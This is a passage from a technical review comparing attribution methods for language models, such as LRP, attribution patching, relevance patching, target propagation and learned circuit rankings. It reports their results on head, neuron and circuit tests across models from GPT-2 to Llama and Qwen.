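Tan and colleagues also ran larger Qwen3 models on the cases where the 0.6B model failed. The logit difference moved towards the better token in most cases, and the relevance of the instruction changed from slightly positive or neutral to negative. They take this as evidence that the larger models improved for the right reasons. However, relevance scores divide the logit difference among the input tokens, so their total tends to become more negative when the difference does. The location of the change is more informative. Relevance changed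 in the instruction, but also in the task description and the answer so far, so the larger models did not improve only by paying more attention to the instruction.

### Models and sizes

| Study | Models | What it compared on them |
|---|---|---|
| Achtibat and colleagues | ViT-B-16, Llama 2-7B, Mixtral 8x7b, Flan-T5-XL | LRP with gradient, attention and perturbation methods |
| Arras and colleagues | BERT-base and large, GPT-2 Small and XL, Llama-3.2-1B and 3B | LRP with ALTI-Logit and simple gradients |
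| You and colleagues | BERT-base | LRP with leave-one-out, integrated gradients and rollout |
| Huang and Chan | Llama-3.1-8B and 70B, Mistral-7B | Gradient, attention and perturbation methods, without LRP |
| Rezaei Jafari and colleagues | Cell2Sentence with 410 million to 2 billion parameters, scGPT | LRP with gene activity and model predictions |
| Tan and colleagues | Mainly Qwen3-0.6B, 1.7B and 4B, and Olmo-3-7B | AttnLRP on different model sizes and stages of training |

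Mixtral 8x7b is the largest model on which these studies ran LRP. Huang and Chan tested other methods on a 70B model, but had to compress its weights to 4 bits each. Achtibat and colleagues list the effect of such compression on LRP as an open question, so larger models may need new tests even if the code runs without changes. All the models have public weights, which LRP requires because it uses internal activations and gradients.

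BERT-base is the only model that these studies together tested with token removal, correlation with leave-one-out and known evidence. But its two sentiment classifiers and the original model used for subjects and verbs were trained differently, so the three tests did not examine exactly the same network.

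## Tests on heads, neurons and circuits

Annotators can't mark a model's important heads or neurons in advance the way they can mark the answer in a passage, so tests on components usually use activation patching as the standard. Patching needs a separate run of the model for each component, so researchers look for faster methods that give nearly the same result, and LRP is one candidate.

### Attribution patching

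Activation patching takes an original prompt x and a patch prompt x′, and measures the effect of a component n as

c(n) = L(x, with n set to n(x′)) − L(x)

Here n(x′) is the component's activation on the patch prompt, and L is usually a logit difference. Researchers average this effect over many pairs of prompts. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads and more than 450,000 MLP neurons, so patching each one separately is rarely practical.

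Attribution patching estimates the same effect from the gradient:

c(n) ≈ (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n

Attribution patching is gradient×input with the patch prompt as the baseline. It estimates the effect of patching every component with two forward passes and one backward pass, but the estimate has the same weaknesses as the gradient.

For example, suppose the final residual stream is (5, 0) and the output direction for a logit difference is (1, −1). With RMSNorm, the root mean square is 3.54 and the logit difference is 5/3.54 = 1.41. If patching changes the stream to (0, 5), the difference becomes −1.41, a change of −2.83. Attribution patching predicts a change of only −1.41. At (5, 0), normalisation cancels the effect of a small change in the first entry, so the gradient-based estimate is half the actual change.

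### Relevance patching

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with the coefficient ρ by which LRP multiplies an activation to get its relevance:

c(n) ≈ (n(x′) − n(x)) · ρ

The amount of computation stays the same. In the example, LRP treats the root mean square as a constant, so ρ is (1, −1)/3.54 and relevance patching (RelP) predicts a change of −2.83. The prediction is exact here because the two streams have the same length.

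RelP can also be less accurate than the gradient. In the earlier example with an embedding, a head and an MLP, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.19. Attribution patching predicts a fall of 0.06, but RelP predicts 0.85, the head's direct share. Holding the normalisation factor constant therefore works better for patching between similar prompts than for removing a component.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list a rule for each part of a transformer, but did not use all of them in their experiments:

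| Part | Rule | Use in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm and RMSNorm | Hold the divisor constant | All models |
| GELU and SiLU | Identity rule | All models |
| Linear layers | Plain, ε or γ rule | Plain rule only |
| Gated MLPs | Equal split | Qwen2 and Gemma 2 |
| Attention | Hold the weights constant | None |

RelP as tested thus sends ordinary gradients through attention, and its results do not measure how well CP-LRP works on components.

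The main experiment used the indirect object identification (IOI) task. Given a prompt such as "After Tom and Anna went to the park, Tom gave a book to", the model should continue with "Anna". The patch prompt swaps the roles of the two names. The table shows the Pearson correlations of attribution patching (AtP) and of RelP with activation patching over 100 prompt pairs.

| Model | MLP outputs: AtP | RelP | Residual stream: AtP | RelP | Attention outputs: AtP | RelP |
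|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.20 | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.72 | 0.98 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
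| Gemma2-2B | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

RelP agreed better with activation patching in 23 of 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small. The gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream and usually small for attention outputs, which is unsurprising because RelP did not change how gradients pass through attention.

Agreement was much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. It was good on the much smaller Qwen2-0.5B, so the architecture alone is probably not the cause. A single task on templated sentences isn't enough to tell whether the problem comes from size.

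Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also used RelP to find circuits, small sets of components that together produce a behaviour. They looked for the circuit that makes verbs agree with their subjects in Pythia-70M, using both neurons and sparse autoencoder features as components. To test a circuit C, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and computed

faithfulness = (L(C) − L(∅)) / (L(M) − L(∅))

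where L(M) is the result for the full model and L(∅) the result with every component averaged. A perfect circuit scores 1, and the model without that circuit should score 0.

RelP's circuits were about as faithful as those from integrated gradients with ten steps, and finding them took a fraction of the compute. When the circuits were made of neurons, RelP's were somewhat more faithful. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

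The evaluation left out the first third of each circuit because early components often respond to particular words that may not recur in the test sentences. This also excludes the layers farthest from the output, where an approximation spans the most layers and so has the most room for error. Removing the autoencoders' errors in the residual stream severely damaged the model's performance, so the features do not capture everything the model uses.

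### Sending the output direction backwards

Direct logit attribution takes the dot product of a component's output with the output direction, and so misses effects through later layers. Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, keep the dot product but change the direction. Their method, LTP, starts with the output direction of the chosen token and carries it backwards through the model, which gives an "effective target" t for every position and layer. At each attention block or MLP, the target gains whatever the block sends back:

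t(before) = t(after) + g(t(after))

The function g treats normalisation factors and activation ratios as constants. In a gated MLP, half of the target goes back through the signal and half through the gate. In an attention head, half goes back through the values, a quarter through the queries and a quarter through the keys.

In the first "New York is" example, a layer-1 head wrote (3, 0) at "York", and a layer-2 head read the first entry from there. The output direction becomes an effective target of (0.5, 0) at "York", so the layer-1 head scores 1.5. Its direct logit attribution was 0, while removing its output would lower the logit by 3. The missing 1.5 would have gone through the layer-2 head's queries and keys, but that head attends only to "York", so the softmax has zero slope and passes nothing back.

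The default weights match AttnLRP's equal split, and LTP uses the softmax rule from Achtibat and colleagues. Apart from the stabiliser ε, the effective target is therefore the modified gradient that AttnLRP multiplies by the embeddings. The results from Jantsch and colleagues show how AttnLRP's rules perform on components. They don't show an improvement over AttnLRP, because the baselines don't include LRP.

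The component test kept only the highest-ranked heads and neurons and measured how much of the correct answer's probability remained as the number kept increased. The table gives the area under the resulting curve (higher is better) on factual prompts and on IOI. The last column shows the results of ranking heads by the size of their activations.

| Model and task | LTP | Attribution patching | Heads by activation size |
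|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 123.5 | 81.4 | 93.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 86.9 | 84.4 | 93.1 |
| Llama-2-7B, facts | 136.5 | 120.8 | 92.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, IOI | 127.2 | 76.3 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, facts | 105.2 | 42.0 | 74.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, IOI | 54.9 | 32.3 | 83.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, facts | 187.6 | 51.7 | 74.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, IOI | 126.9 | 54.1 | 78.5 |

LTP beat attribution patching on all of these models, by a wide margin on the largest, but attribution patching had the higher recovery score on GPT-2 Large. Scores above 100 mean the partial model gave the answer a higher probability than the full model did, because it left out components that lowered that probability.

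Ranking by activation size gave the best results in two comparisons on IOI, although this ranking does not depend on which output is being explained. Jantsch and colleagues point out that LTP explains a single logit, so it misses components that help by lowering the logits of competing tokens. Explaining the difference between two logits would capture this effect for one competing token.

They also compared LTP with activation patching on all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 IOI prompts. The Pearson correlation was 0.80, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. The rank correlation was only 0.39 over all heads, but 0.905 among those with a real effect. About 900 heads had almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise. A high Pearson correlation can therefore depend on a small number of heads, and the same is true of the RelP results.

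LTP's advantage on input tokens varied with the task. The score was recovery minus the probability left after removing the top tokens. On Llama-3.1-8B, LTP scored 74.8 on question answering, compared with 72.4 for average attention weights, and 30.2 on film reviews, compared with 11.9 for the best baseline.

LTP's speed advantage grows with the length of the text. On the short factual prompts, LTP took 5 seconds, and activation patching and DePass each took about 15. On the longer question-answering passages, LTP took 129 seconds and the other two took about an hour and a half. All three needed similar amounts of memory.

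LTP can also be used to compare fixed attention weights with the equal split, because its route weights are adjustable. Sending everything through the values and signals reproduces CP-LRP with frozen gates. The scores below are again recovery minus disruption on Llama-3.1-8B.

| Attention weights | Gates | Components, IOI | Tokens, film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 30.0 | 27.4 |
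| Constant | Equal split | 29.1 | 28.4 |
| Equal split | Constant | 45.0 | 26.2 |
| Equal split | Equal split | 87.7 | 38.3 |

Both treatments matter, and more for components than for tokens, probably because some components supply only a query, a key or a gate. The equal split may not be the best division. Sending 90% of the MLP's target through the gate raised the IOI score to 153.4, but the derivation gives no particular reason to choose 90%, and sending 80% through the gate scored slightly below the equal split on film reviews.

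### Learned attribution

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, learn a ranking of components by gradient descent instead of deriving it from a backward pass. Each component has a score s, which starts at zero. Every training step then does the following:

1. It picks a random number k of components to keep.
2. It gives each component a weight α = sigmoid(s + c), choosing c so that the weights add up to k.
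3. It runs the model with each component's output replaced by α times that output plus 1 − α times its value on a counterfactual prompt.
4. It adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer.

Because k changes at every step, one ranking works for circuits of all sizes.

The paper compares this method with LRP on 12 model-task combinations from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. For each ranking, the test keeps the top components and replaces the others with their values on the counterfactual prompt. The circuit score is the area under the curve of the fraction of the original logit difference that remains. A random ranking scores about 0.25. Compactness measures how often the model still prefers the right answer, giving more weight to small circuits. Both averages below come from the validation set.

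| Method | Circuit score | Compactness | Circuit score, IOI on GPT-2 | Circuit score, IOI on Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient×input | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| RelP with constant attention weights | 0.72 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 1.11 |
| RelP with ordinary gradients in attention | 0.85 | 0.29 | 1.41 | 0.41 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 | 1.40 | 1.88 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 | 0.47 | 1.54 | 1.52 |
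| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 | 1.83 | 2.22 |

On the test set, Matryoshka attribution beat AttnLRP in all 12 combinations, with an average lead of 0.74 in the circuit score. Part of this lead arises because Matryoshka attribution trains on the same kind of logit difference that the benchmark measures. A score near 2 also means that the circuits enlarge the original logit difference instead of reproducing it. Matryoshka attribution has a much smaller lead over AttnLRP and integrated gradients on compactness, which does not reward enlarging the difference.

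Matryoshka attribution gives one ranking per task and needs pairs of prompts for training, whereas AttnLRP can explain a single prompt. For whole heads and MLPs, the two methods use similar amounts of compute. Matryoshka attribution takes 500 backward passes per task, and AttnLRP takes between 100 and 1,000, depending on the amount of data.

AttnLRP and both versions of RelP differ only in how they treat attention, so comparing them is informative about LRP itself. RelP with ordinary gradients, the version closest to the original experiments, did as well as AttnLRP on GPT-2 but far worse on Llama-3.1-8B, so the high correlations on GPT-2 do not carry over to every model. The only difference between the two methods is that AttnLRP halves the gradient at the two products in each head. This reduces the credit for information that passes through many heads, which looked like a drawback, but it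 improved the results considerably on Llama-3.1-8B, possibly because it keeps errors from growing across many layers.

Arora and colleagues also found that results from the weak gradient methods differed from the learned ranking mainly on MLPs, not heads. This fits the RelP experiments, where attribution patching had its worst correlations on MLP outputs.

Activation patching itself trailed Matryoshka attribution by 0.92 on the test set, a larger gap than AttnLRP's. Patching measures one component at a time, so it gives low ranks to heads that can replace each other. A method that reproduced patching's results perfectly would make the same mistake, so agreeing with patching is a different goal from finding circuits.

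### Attribution graphs

A ranking shows which components matter but not how they affect one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) map these effects in attribution graphs. They replace the MLPs with a network trained to imitate them using sparse features, and add error terms for the part of the MLPs' output that this network fails to reproduce. They then hold the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed at their values for the given prompt, as CP-LRP does.

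Everything between two features is now linear. The effect of an earlier feature on the input of a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number, which sums over all the paths between them:

effect of s on t = aₛ · w(s→t)

Unlike CP-LRP, the graph doesn't need a rule for passing relevance through an activation function, because each feature is a separate node and the calculation stops at the feature's input.

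Like CP-LRP, the graph therefore cannot explain why a head attended where it did. A feature that acts only on a head's queries or keys has no connection through that head. Changing such a feature in the real model would change the attention weights, so researchers have to test the graph's predictions by intervening in the model.

### Direct shares in reward models

Direct attribution is also linear and takes little compute, but it can identify different components than activation patching does. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the two methods in reward models, which score the quality of a response and help train other language models. A reward model has a single output direction instead of one for each token, so its score divides among components as a logit does.

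The comparison covered two models based on Llama with 8 billion parameters, Skywork and ArmoRM. For one pair of better and worse responses in each category, Nadaf ranked all 64 attention blocks and MLPs by the size of their direct share and by the effect of swapping their outputs between the two responses. The rank correlations were:

| Model | Helpfulness | Correctness | Safety | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
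| Skywork | −0.445 | −0.255 | −0.067 | −0.256 |
| ArmoRM | −0.282 | 0.125 | 0.075 | −0.027 |

On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the largest direct shares (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91). The largest patching effects came from the first two MLPs (30.31 and 11.53) and the first attention block (6.09), while patching the late MLPs had almost no effect.

Nadaf attributes the gap to redundancy, meaning that other components compensate for a late MLP. Such self-repair cannot explain the result for the last MLP, because only the final normalisation comes after it. That MLP may have contributed similar amounts to both responses, in which case swapping its output would change little.

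The experiment also patched each component at every position, whereas a direct share counts only the final position. Swapping the first MLP's output across a whole response replaces much of the information about which words the response contains, so a large effect is expected. The results give a clear reason not to use direct shares to predict the effect of an intervention, but each correlation comes from only one pair, so they are weak evidence of how large the gap typically is. The difference in running time is more certain. Direct attribution took about 10 seconds per pair, and patching all 64 components took about 30 minutes.

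### Editing neurons in Phi-1.5

Achtibat and colleagues used AttnLRP to choose neurons to edit in Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft. Changing the activations of these neurons changed the model's continuation from "Arctic" to "candy store". This shows that relevance can identify neurons that affect the output, but one successful edit does not show how often the procedure works or whether a simpler method would have found the same neurons.
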